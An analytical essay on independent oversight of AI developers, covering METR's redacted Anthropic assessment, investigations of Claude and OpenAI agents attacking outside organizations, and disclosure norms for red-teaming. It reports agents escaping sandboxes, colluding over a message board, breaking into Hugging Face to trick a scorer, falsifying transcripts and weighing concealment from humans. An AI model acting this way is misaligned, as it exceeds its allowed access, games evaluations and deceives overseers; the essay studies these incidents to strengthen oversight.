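Sam McCandlish, who is responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he wrote that the details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR.

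Anthropic could remove trade secrets from the sabotage reports without weakening the argument, because they were mostly incidental to the question of safety. But the November assessment was about what makes Anthropic faster, and an answer detailed enough for an outsider to check may well be detailed enough for a competitor to use. If a rival learned that one kind of training had brought most of the gains, or that a feared shortage had not mattered, it would know where to invest.

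This justification covers almost anything a company would want to hide from competitors anyway. A developer that cared only about its lead would have removed the same passages and could have given the same explanation, so outsiders cannot tell which motive was behind the redactions. METR could perhaps identify which passages would really help a rival, but it has not published such a breakdown.

The redactions also did more harm than they would have if the evidence had been clear. If the hidden data had pointed in one direction, a trustworthy reader could have reported that. But according to METR, much of it allowed several plausible interpretations, and both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to fit it together. Another group of experts might have read the same 100 pages and arrived at 1.4. No one can reconstruct the result from released models alone, either. Zvi, who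 accepts METR's finding, concedes that someone looking only at those models could still argue that progress jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace.

METR's judgment is easier to trust because its team changed their views substantially in response to the evidence. Zvi notes that the team had not expected substantial acceleration, and one of its researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but this is weaker support than it would be if the finding were plainly bad for Anthropic. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and investors may be happy to hear that its models are improving twice as fast.

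More people could read METR's full report without its being published. Kelsey Piper, the journalist who exposed OpenAI's exit agreements, suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Building on this, Zvi says Congress should ask for METR's full report. A second team of evaluators could also read the full text and state whether they would have reached the same estimate. Each additional reader would increase the risk of a leak. METR had two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key to some public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Still, a second reading would answer the objection about ambiguous evidence, and competitors would learn nothing unless the material leaked.

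### The August report and what it left out

On the day it released the assessment, METR also published a review of what Anthropic had told the public about automated research in its August 2026 risk report. METR had seen the public version, a private version and other unpublished data. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's finding that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

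In August, Anthropic had written that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). This may have been literally true. If Anthropic is improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, and AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra 0.9, then AI alone would bring the pace to about 1.7 times the old one, which is less than double. Anthropic's report also covered events only up to July 15, as Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out, while METR's estimate is for October.

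But a reader told "not yet twice as fast" cannot tell a 1.2-fold speedup from a 1.9-fold one. Buyers in Grossman's apple market would infer from such a vague statement that the true figure was close to the threshold, but few readers of a long corporate risk report are that suspicious. METR had raised a related problem in its May review, when Anthropic was asking whether AI could fully automate research. It warned that a large acceleration could come well before that point.

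Anthropic's published figures rose over the autumn. Its documentation gave a speedup of at least 1.5 times for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.7 times for Haiku 5.5. METR reached 1.9 by including newer models that Anthropic had not released. The rise could equally reflect real acceleration or increasing candor, and the redactions limited how much detail METR could give.

Of everything METR published about Anthropic, its finding on the August report is probably the best test of its freedom to criticize. METR depended on Anthropic's cooperation, but it said in the same month as the share sale that the company had described its own risks too mildly. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, went further and wrote that, from her reading of the assessment and Anthropic's scaling policy, the company already seemed to have crossed the policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration. McCandlish promised a report on where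 Anthropic stood.

On October 20, METR had reviewed another section of the August report, about misaligned behavior in high-stakes settings. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi says METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low, much as it had in March and May.

### The inquiry into Claude's attacks on real organizations

In four known cases, Claude models attacked the systems of real organizations during security exercises. Misconfigured test environments let the models reach the internet, although they had been told they could not. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four cases independently.

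The terms of that agreement do not appear to be public, so outsiders do not know which records METR may see, whether it may question the models or interview staff, or what Anthropic may redact. As of December 5, METR's website showed no report on the incidents. In July, METR published an outline of the questions such an investigation should answer, the access it might need and how to share the results. Readers can compare the agreement's terms with that outline when the terms are published.

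The scope of the records matters here because the dispute is about what the models believed. In the fourth case, an early version of Opus 4.6 took over a stranger's machine in January 2026. Anthropic's preliminary investigation found that the model seemed to think the machine was part of the exercise, and that it considered the possibility of an unrelated victim in only 1 percent of its passages of reasoning. An investigator would need the complete logs, not a selection, to check that figure.

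In its March review, METR drew some comfort from the weeks Opus 4.6 had spent in public use without a major incident. That statement was accurate, because the January attack happened in a test of an early version. But Anthropic had not yet discovered the attack when METR wrote the review.

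## OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research: investigating the Hugging Face incident

Before Anthropic signed its agreement with METR over Claude's attacks on outside organizations, METR carried out a similar inquiry at OpenAI. The OpenAI agreement is easier to study because the investigators published its main terms along with their findings.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. The test used AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, and the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July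 16. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that OpenAI traced it to its own agents on July 20 and announced this the next day. By then the agents had also gained administrator access to a cluster of OpenAI's research computers.

### Seven questions and a fixed set of dates

OpenAI announced the outside investigation before anyone knew what it would find. OpenAI (2026) said in a note dated July 29 that METR and Redwood Research would assess how the models had behaved and would publish the terms and scope of their engagement, and their findings. The investigators reached their agreement with the company the same day and started work that evening. Because the announcement was public, OpenAI could not have dropped the report without people noticing.

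Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR investigated the incident with Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. The three investigators took no payment, in line with METR's policy, but used about $400,000 of free computing credits to analyze the data.

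The agreement allowed them to answer seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI intend them for release?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they take steps to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did the nature of the test contribute to their misbehavior?

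The first six closely resemble questions that METR had proposed for such inquiries. OpenAI asked for the seventh, and the investigators found that the test did contribute. The creators of ExploitGym, the set of hacking tasks that OpenAI was using, estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. Agents stuck on impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat.

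But the agreement excluded the question of how the behavior had arisen in training. The investigators could therefore report that the test was partly to blame, but not whether OpenAI's training was too. In its own account, OpenAI reported that agents had increasingly probed hidden files and system settings during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had then reinforced this behavior. The investigators had no mandate to check that analysis.

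OpenAI set the investigation's scope as June 26 to July 13. It told the investigators that it chose June 26 because a model first gained administrator access to an internal software service that day, and July 13 because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place then. Nearly all the records the investigators saw dated from July 7 or later, which is probably why The Indian Express described the scope as a single week.

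These dates excluded several events in OpenAI's timeline. The first agent left a message for others on May 12, and agents reached the internet on May 26. From July 13 to July 19, they turned back to OpenAI's internal network and obtained administrator access to the research cluster. The agreement also ruled out any assessment of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the company's own investigation or its planned fixes. The investigators could not ask whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

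The investigators also could not run the main model, which accounted for about 95 percent of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and told them that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution with a model that had just broken into another company, but it limited the investigators to records of what the model had done. They could not find out, for example, whether it would have behaved better on a task it could solve.

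### What OpenAI could remove from the report

METR and Redwood got better publication terms for the Hugging Face investigation than METR had accepted from OpenAI a few weeks earlier. In June, METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and METR (2026) noted at the top of its post that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the post. At the outset of the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood secured the right to describe the general scope and terms of their engagement.

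OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. This right was broad, because almost everything the investigators learned was non-public until they published it. The terms the investigators describe do not include Dario Amodei's proposed ban on removing findings merely because they are unfavorable.

OpenAI and the investigators tried to agree on wording to mark each redaction. If OpenAI removed something important and they could not agree on how to describe the removal, the investigators could signal this in a redaction statement at the start of the report. In the published statement, the investigators wrote that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions noted in the text.

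As with METR's November assessment of Anthropic, the investigators could vouch for the passages they had written but not for evidence they had never seen. Their conclusions concern only the seven questions, so the statement could have stayed the same even if OpenAI had struck out a sentence about the compromise of its own network. The statement also does not cover changes short of redaction. The investigators made corrections and changed structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments on the drafts, and a reader cannot tell whether this softened any criticism.

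The statement also excludes redactions that the investigators marked in the text, so readers have to look for those in the 91-page report. Some are trivial, such as parts of the agents' names. Others are harder to judge. OpenAI removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model, citing intellectual property. It also redacted part of the investigators' estimate of how much agent activity is missing from the records because the agents' virtual computers sometimes reset. One calculation gave 7.5 percent. The investigators thought this was too high and estimated 3 to 4 percent instead, but OpenAI redacted their reasons, so readers can't check the lower estimate.

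OpenAI also limited how much of the agents' raw reasoning the investigators could quote. These models write out their reasoning as they work, and the exact words are often the best evidence of what an agent was trying to do. The private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 excerpts, but the public version could include only thirty, again for intellectual property reasons. The investigators chose the ones they thought most important and paraphrased others.

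A direct quotation lets readers disagree with the investigators' interpretation. One agent considered keeping a hacking method off the message board "to avoid swarm and service patch". The investigators thought it might have wanted to stop humans from noticing and fixing the flaw, but they were unsure. Another agent reasoned about whether it could use a trick for faking records to fool the test's scoring system. That passage was not among the thirty, and the investigators were too unsure of its meaning to paraphrase it, so they reported only that the agent seemed uncertain.

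On the day the report came out, OpenAI published what appears to be the original of a passage that the investigators had paraphrased. The agent, considering work that would not help its own task, wrote, "Yet collective may yield generic route if someone frees time." In the investigators' version, the work "might free other agents’ time and they could find a generally useful approach". The paraphrase is close but much easier to read. OpenAI evidently did not consider this passage secret. It may have feared that a large collection of excerpts would show competitors how it trains models to reason, which would explain a limit on the number of excerpts.

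METR and Redwood had less freedom to publish in an overlapping review of how OpenAI monitors its own AI agents. The review ran from July 21 to August 11, with escorted access on the premises. According to CNA, they agreed to publish only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact. The summary came out in October. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose the redactions, so readers cannot tell whether anything important is missing.

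### How the investigators got more data

The Hugging Face agreement originally allowed the investigators two days on the premises. They began with about 80 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning, and a partial copy of the message board. They asked for more, and OpenAI gave them about 200 further transcripts and a full copy of the board, which arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, they warned that they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know enough about how OpenAI had put the data together or how much was missing.

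On August 3 the investigators told OpenAI that it could either supply a much broader set of records or let them publish using the existing ones, as long as they clearly described the gaps. OpenAI preferred to go ahead with the existing records because assembling the rest would take substantial time. It also invited the investigators back to clear up their questions.

During the second visit, the investigators measured the gap by picking 100 messages at random. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators searched their transcripts for the agents that had written those 15. They found only three. A later, more detailed search by OpenAI found six. The investigators therefore warned in the draft they submitted on August 7 that their transcripts were missing most of the activity related to the attack.

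OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts held roughly 30 percent of the activity. It then invited the investigators back a second time to analyze a more complete set of transcripts. They specified what they would need to verify that the new set was complete, and OpenAI agreed to provide most of it.

| Visit | Transcripts | Processing limit (tokens, or short pieces of text, per minute) | Agent activity covered |
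|---|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80, then about 285 | 40 million | Unknown at the time |
| August 5–6 | About 285 | 180 million | Roughly 30 percent |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 | 400 million | Just over 90 percent |

OpenAI's terms of access also limited how fast the three investigators could run AI models over the transcripts. Most transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so this limit determined how much they could examine. OpenAI raised it twice at their request.

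The investigators had no power to demand any of this, but they could measure what was missing and put the figure in their draft. OpenAI could then publish alongside a report stating that the investigators had seen less than a third of the relevant activity, redact the figure and risk an unfavorable redaction statement, or supply the data. It had also promised the public a report, which made the project harder to abandon. OpenAI may also have wanted a better answer, since it used the investigators' work in its own analysis. The early right to describe the terms probably helped, because the investigators could tell readers how little time and access they had started with.

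The extra data changed the findings, leading to two discoveries that a report based on the first visit alone would have missed. The investigators first thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, referred to a stage in a large project. On the third visit they learned that it was a name, usually for an agent that had coordinated much of the other agents' work. They also discovered that agents had falsified parts of at least 96 of the transcripts the investigation relied on. All the cases they found were small tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

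All of these concessions gave the investigators more evidence on the questions they already had. The seven questions and the dates stayed the same.

Six days was still very little time for this much material. The investigators could read the logs only in OpenAI's offices, so they could not recheck them when doubts arose during writing. They describe one agent that reluctantly agreed to sacrifice its own task for an experiment, but they added this story after leaving and could not confirm that the agent did so. They ran twelve AI searches over all the transcripts for particular kinds of behavior, but did not have time to read and use much of the analysis from three of them.

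Because of the time limit, the investigators also had to rely on AI for most of the reading. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made errors that they did not notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying. One of its summaries did not make clear that an agent's disguised change to Hugging Face's code was malicious. Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous", according to The Indian Express. The investigators saw no sign that the model was lying to them, but were not confident they would have caught it. With more time or a larger team, people could have checked much more of its work.

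### How the hope of future invitations affected the report

In a footnote, the investigators acknowledge that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and that they worried their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. They say this worry influenced their judgment calls when drafting, editing and discussing redactions, but they stand by their substantive claims and conclusions.

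In the redaction dispute described earlier, the evaluator was protecting its own access. Here the investigators were also concerned about inquiries that others might later conduct at other companies. METR's refusal of fees does not reduce this concern, which may be stronger in an evaluator that cares about the public interest than in one that cares only about itself. The concern could have an effect without any threat from OpenAI, and nothing suggests that OpenAI made one.

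The investigators were honest to admit this, but the admission is of little use to readers because the footnote does not identify the passages affected. Since the investigators vouch for their substantive claims, the effect was presumably greater on tone, emphasis and which points they chose to dispute. That is a reason to treat their praise of OpenAI more cautiously than their findings. They thanked the company repeatedly and wrote that the exercise "sets an excellent precedent". They may well mean it, given how much data OpenAI eventually shared, but investigators who hoped to be invited back would probably have written much the same thing.

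### What METR had asked for in July

On July 28, the day before the agreement, METR published a proposal for investigating serious incidents in which AI agents act against their developers' intentions. METR wanted independent researchers to lead these investigations or at least review them in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Investigators would establish what the agents did and what motivated them, then look for the cause in training. The table compares the proposal with what OpenAI allowed.

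| METR's proposal | The OpenAI agreement |
|---|---|
| Run all the models involved and try to reproduce the behavior | The investigators could run GPT-5.6 Sol but not the main model |
| See complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident | They saw about 1,300 transcripts, most of the activity within the dates in scope |
| Interview staff | They spoke with nine researchers in some depth |
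| Search the training data for similar incidents | Out of scope |
| For the most thorough inquiries, remove parts of the training data and study the effect | Out of scope |
| Ask whether agents deceived people or colluded with one another | In scope |
| Ask which safeguards were active | They noted that some filters were off, but could not assess the safeguards |
| Ask whether agents would have done something worse in other circumstances | Out of scope |
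| Ask whether the planned fixes address the cause | Out of scope |
| Take weeks or months for a full inquiry | Six days on the premises |

OpenAI gave the investigators most of what they needed to establish what the agents did during the attack, but very little that would explain why the agents were disposed to do it or whether they would do it again. Those questions matter most to anyone deciding whether to trust a developer's next model, but they involve training data and methods, which developers guard most closely.

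METR accepted in its proposal that a narrower first investigation could give the public basic facts sooner, and OpenAI's agreement fits that description fairly well. It came only eight days after OpenAI admitted responsibility, while the company's own investigation was still under way. A narrow scope is easier to defend as a first stage than as the whole inquiry, but the published terms did not commit OpenAI to a second stage.

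### Whether the investigation was independent

OpenAI's blog post called the investigation independent. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* described it as a third-party assessment that had informed OpenAI's own analysis. Critics objected to the word "independent" because OpenAI set the dates, agreed to the questions, supplied the records, could redact the text and could decline to invite the same people next time. They argued that hardly any other industry would call a report produced on such terms independent.

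The objection is right about the inquiry as a whole but less so about the analysis. OpenAI controlled what the investigators could ask and see, but the investigators designed their own tests, found the gap in the data and drew their own conclusions. They also did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so they could not have adjusted their findings to match it.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, was more troubled by the investigation's scope. According to The Indian Express, he said it had covered only a small part of what happened and "arguably not even the most important parts". He thought the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure probably mattered more for judging how severe the incident was and whether the company was fixing the problem. Since Redwood was one of the two organizations that took part, his remarks also suggest that the terms left it free to criticize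 them.

His point is persuasive, partly because Hugging Face had already examined its own systems and published a technical account of the attack that METR and Redwood were allowed to study. Only OpenAI held the corresponding evidence about the intrusion into its own network. It hired advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings, but the public knows about that work mainly through OpenAI. The agreement therefore kept METR and Redwood away from the part of the incident where an outside account would have added the most.

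OpenAI replied that it had invited the researchers into its offices and supported the publication of their report. A spokesperson called the collaboration an important precedent and promised that the company would use the lessons to better support future independent investigations. In the reply, as The Indian Express reports it, OpenAI does not explain why the compromise of its systems was out of scope. OpenAI's own technical report does cover the compromise. It spans the full two months, but in less depth than the investigators' account of the attack.

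Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, disagreed that trade secrets justify such tight limits. She argued that outside experts get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, even though the companies behind those systems also care about their intellectual property. But METR and Redwood had access only by invitation, while inspectors in those industries often have a legal right of entry.

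Some critics thought the investigators should have publicly withdrawn once they knew how much OpenAI was excluding. The investigators had some leverage, because OpenAI had announced their involvement and would have had to explain their departure. Withdrawing publicly might have won them a wider scope, but it might also have left the public with only OpenAI's account. They had to decide before they knew how much more data the company would share.

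Because METR and Redwood stayed, the investigation produced facts that OpenAI had not published. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, credits them with counting the agents involved and explaining their motive. In July, OpenAI had described the attack as an attempt to steal solutions to the test. The investigators found that the agents had worked out how to produce the required answers within hours of setting up their main message board. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so they could trick it into accepting those answers as legitimate. OpenAI's August account also discusses the agents' preoccupation with the scorer, but it is unclear whether the company reached this conclusion separately or learned it from the investigators' drafts.

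Some of the findings that remained after OpenAI's redactions are unflattering. The investigators searched all the transcripts for agents that had considered warning a human about the hacking or cheating. They found between three and six that had considered it and none that had tried.

The investigators also reported, in OpenAI's favor, that the agents' instructions told them to exploit only one specified vulnerability and warned them that any other approach would fail. Forlini points out that OpenAI's technical report leaves out the prompt, so a reader of that report might suspect that careless instructions had caused the trouble. The investigators' account of the instructions is easier to believe than the same claim from OpenAI would have been, because they had the transcripts and did not work for the company.

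OpenAI itself disclosed one of the most damaging facts, which the investigators had no opportunity to examine. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access. When agents caused an outage in early July, the leaders handling the response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. OpenAI restarted the tests, and the attack on Hugging Face followed within days. The May warning fell outside the dates and questions covered by the agreement, so OpenAI is the only source for who knew what and when.

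## Researchers who test without a negotiated agreement

METR and Redwood Research could press OpenAI for more data because they already had an agreement with it. Most people who find a flaw in an AI system have no negotiated agreement with the developer. They work at security firms or universities, or test systems as a hobby. The only terms that apply to them are ones the developer wrote alone: the terms of service every customer accepts and, at some companies, the rules of a bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for reporting security flaws.

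The developer can suspend the researcher's account, refuse to pay the bounty or threaten to sue, and the researcher can harm the developer by publishing the flaw. Whistleblower laws rarely protect the researcher, since the researcher does not work for the developer.

### Cathedral and Anthropic

Cathedral is a startup that sells AI security tools to companies and the US government. Its founders came from the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office. In October 2026, Cathedral reported through Anthropic's bug bounty that its AI agents had entered some of Anthropic's internal business systems via software Anthropic buys from other companies. The Washington Post reviewed a draft of Cathedral's report. The table draws on 凤凰网's Chinese account of the Post's story, *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026).

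| Point | Cathedral | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | Less than 12 hours | Cathedral had already spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software |
| What Cathedral reached | Meeting records, details of salaries and job offers, and staff messages about advanced models | A limited part of its sales, personnel and IT systems, including some business contacts and basic account records, but no model weights, AI system code or customer conversations |
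| Conduct | It kept its access to data to an absolute minimum, as good research practice requires | It did not fully follow the bounty rules or truthfully disclose everything it had done |
| Importance | A wake-up call for American companies | Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security |

The companies agree on most of the facts. The 12 hours cover only the agents' work, which followed days of failed attempts, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. Anthropic said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company cut off access the same day. It told federal officials, disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed a fix, and found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws.

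Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, read the report at the Post's invitation and thought Cathedral had found significant problems. Stamos said that every company takes on risk when it connects outside software to its systems, but that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

The argument about conduct is harder to settle because the two companies appealed to different rules. Anthropic relied on the terms of its bounty program, which it wrote and interprets, while Cathedral relied on the customs of security research, which have no official arbiter. Anthropic's most serious charge is that Cathedral did not disclose everything it did. If true, this matters because a company that does not know what an intruder touched cannot be sure what to repair or whom to warn. To decide who is right, an outsider would need both Anthropic's records of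 its systems and Cathedral's records of its agents.

Anthropic's bounty rules can give people permission to test Anthropic's own systems, but not those of its suppliers. A researcher who follows a weakness from one company's system into another's can therefore lose the bounty's protection. Cathedral says it notified the suppliers, and it has not named them publicly.

Both companies stood to gain or lose from how the public understood the intrusion. Cathedral had raised $160 million at a valuation of $1.4 billion, and a well-known target was good advertising for a security firm. A senior administration official told the Post that the report had circulated inside the government and that three federal agencies had recently signed contracts with Cathedral. On November 2, days after the story appeared, OpenAI announced that Cathedral would help test its defenses. People familiar with Cathedral's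 plans said it had wanted to highlight the security problems of leading AI developers. That may also be true, even if the publicity helped Cathedral win customers.

The bounty payment was trivial for both sides, but Anthropic had reason to describe the intrusion as minor because its stock market debut was about three weeks away. It was also in conflict with the Trump administration, which had barred its technology from federal systems after Anthropic refused to allow certain military and surveillance uses. A report that alarmed officials could therefore hurt Anthropic more than it would hurt most companies.

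### Legal protection and protected access

Cathedral was well placed to quarrel publicly with Anthropic. It had money, prominent investors and contacts in government, and neither account of the dispute mentions a threat to sue. A doctoral student whose research depends on a $20 subscription is in a much weaker position.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) addresses the problems of researchers like that student. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Longpre and colleagues reviewed the policies of seven developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Cohere, Inflection and Midjourney. They found that the terms these companies use to stop misuse also discourage honest safety testing, because researchers fear suspensions and lawsuits. Some developers ran special access programs for researchers, but the developers chose whom to admit.

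"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposed that developers make two voluntary commitments. The first, a legal safe harbor, is a promise not to take legal action over good-faith research in the public interest, as long as the researcher follows established practice for reporting security flaws. The second, a technical safe harbor, is a promise not to close the researcher's account for doing that work.

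Suppose a researcher values publishing a finding at 3. She sees a 30 percent chance of losing an account worth 12 to her and a 2 percent chance of a lawsuit that would cost her 200. Her expected losses are 3.6 from the account and 4 from the lawsuit, so she stays quiet. A legal safe harbor would remove only the lawsuit risk, and a technical safe harbor would remove only the risk to her account. Either remaining loss is more than 3, so she publishes only if the developer offers both protections.

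This assumes that the developer keeps its promises, which is why Longpre and colleagues gave most weight to who judges good faith. They wrote that the decision should not be "at the sole discretion" of the company, as it was under Meta's and Anthropic's policies in 2024. If the researcher thinks there is an even chance that the developer will decide she acted in bad faith, the two promises remove only half of her expected loss, and the remaining 3.8 is enough to keep her quiet. She will probably worry most about that judgment when her finding is embarrassing to the developer, which is also when the public would most want to hear it.

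The Cathedral dispute shows why a neutral judge would help the developer too. Anthropic wrote the rules, was the target of the intrusion, and then accused Cathedral of breaking those rules. Even if the accusation is entirely correct, readers have little reason to take Anthropic's word over Cathedral's. They would have had much more reason to believe a ruling from someone who had seen both sides' records, whether it hurt or helped Cathedral.

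Several of the same researchers restated the proposal for lawmakers in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a Stanford University policy brief. A larger group, again including Longpre, then wrote *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), which called for a standard form for reporting AI flaws, disclosure programs that accept more than security bugs, and shared infrastructure for sending one report to every company the flaw affects.

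The 2024 review cannot show which developers protect researchers at the end of 2026, because companies can rewrite their terms at any time. A bounty is not a safe harbor, though companies often describe the two on the same page. Anthropic runs two bounties through HackerOne, a company that manages such programs, according to TechRadar. One pays for technical flaws in its systems, and the other pays invited researchers for universal jailbreaks, which get around Claude's safety protections in general. Someone who discovers that a model gives more dangerous medical advice in Portuguese than in English has found neither. That person's protection depends on the ordinary terms of service and how the company chooses to enforce them.

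### How coordinated disclosure works

Software companies and security researchers fought over publication for decades before coordinated disclosure became the usual compromise. The researcher gives the company a head start, and the company accepts that the head start will end. Practice varies, but Anthropic's new schedule for flaws that its Claude models find in other organizations' software gives concrete numbers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* describes the schedule, which applies to flaws reported from January 1, 2027:

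1. Anthropic reports the flaw privately to whoever maintains the software, with guidance on repairing it and, where possible, a patch.
2. If nobody answers within 15 days, it aims to bring in an outside coordinator. Until now it has waited 30 days.
3. The maintainer has 30 days to repair a serious flaw, down from 90, and 45 days to repair any other. If attackers are already using the flaw, the deadline is seven days.
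4. Once a patch is available, Anthropic waits another 30 days before it publishes full technical details, so that users have time to install the patch.
5. If the deadline passes without a repair, Anthropic can publish anyway.

The final step gives the finder leverage. A company can ignore a report without losing anything while the researcher stays patient, but a deadline stops it from keeping the matter quiet indefinitely, so its position without an agreement gets worse every day. Setting the number of days in advance also makes the timing harder to manipulate. It is hard for a researcher who follows a published schedule to wait for the week of a stock market listing, or for a company to claim that the researcher did.

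Researchers still disagree about how long companies should have to fix a flaw before it is made public. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, now publishes after 90 days even if the company hasn't fixed the flaw. It will shorten this to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. It applies the same deadline to every flaw because, it argues, attackers are just as likely to find a mild one. Anthropic gives companies less time to fix serious flaws. Both are moving toward shorter deadlines, in Anthropic's case because if one AI model can find a flaw, another probably will soon.

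Anthropic's schedule covers flaws that it reports to others, but generally not flaws that outsiders report to Anthropic. It gives a volunteer who maintains a free software library 30 days to repair a serious flaw before Anthropic may publish it. A researcher who finds a serious flaw at Anthropic cannot hold the company to the same schedule. The researcher can still announce a deadline, but publishing the flaw when the deadline passes may break the bounty rules.

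In the Cathedral case, the newspaper story appeared less than a month after the private report, and the suppliers had confirmed their repairs by then. For the flaws themselves, this is roughly the result coordinated disclosure should produce. The two sides fought over how the flaws were described, which no disclosure schedule covers.

Deadlines work only if someone can make the repairs in time. Anthropic's Project Glasswing offers its models to security researchers to find flaws in software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports an analysis of the project's public ledger by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck. By November 2 the ledger contained 5,276 distinct, validated flaws, and maintainers had publicly fixed 217 of them, or about 4 percent. The ledger may be missing some fixes, but only 15 had appeared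 there since September.

Many reports are also wrong. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, received 45 reports from Anthropic through Glasswing and had analyzed 34 by early November. Nineteen described no vulnerability, and he had confirmed six as minor ones. A maintainer with dozens of reports like these and a 30-day limit could easily miss a serious one. Anthropic has responded by giving maintainers 30 more days on serious flaws that had already passed the 90-day deadline, which is sensible but also shows that the finder decides how strictly to enforce a deadline.

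### Flaws that a patch cannot remove

Coordinated disclosure assumes that a particular company can repair the flaw and that the repair will last. Both assumptions are reasonable for the business software in the Cathedral case but much weaker for the behavior of an AI model.

A programmer can often fix a software bug by changing a few lines of code, then confirm that the old attack fails. A jailbreak exploits something the model learned in training, which the developer can't remove that way. The developer can add a filter that blocks the reported prompt, but a reworded version may still work. It can also retrain the model, but that takes longer and can cause other problems. If it has released the model's weights for anyone to download, it can't recall the copies.

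So it is often unclear when the "time to repair" has ended. Darin Fredde of Ridge Security told TechRadar that the real test of Anthropic's repairs after the Cathedral intrusion was independent verification that the routes were closed. Verifying a repair is harder for a jailbreak, because a tester would have to try many variations and could report only how often they succeeded. If the success rate fell from 60 percent to 5 percent, a developer and a researcher could disagree about whether the developer had fixed the flaw.

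Some flaws also affect several developers' models. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou and colleagues (2023) used open models to generate strings of text that disabled safety training, and found that many of the strings also worked on commercial chatbots from other companies. They told the companies before publishing. The companies could block the specific strings in the paper, but the method could produce new ones.

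Suppose five developers share a flaw, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of reducing it to an acceptable level within 30 days. The chance that all five succeed is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent, so a researcher who publishes on day 30 will probably leave at least one developer's users exposed. Waiting for the slowest developer risks a leak, and the risk is greater when more developers know about the flaw. If each of the five independently has a 5 percent chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 23 percent. Because the developers compete, one that has finished its own repair may be in no hurry to help the others.

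Ordinary software has a version of this problem, and recent experience is discouraging. In November 2026 researchers at Alt Security reported dozens of flaws in products that use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced for connecting AI assistants to other systems. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reports that the suppliers had fixed the five flaws the researchers named publicly, but many of the others, disclosed only in private, remained unfixed. Publicity may have prompted the fixes, or the researchers may have named only flaws that were already fixed.

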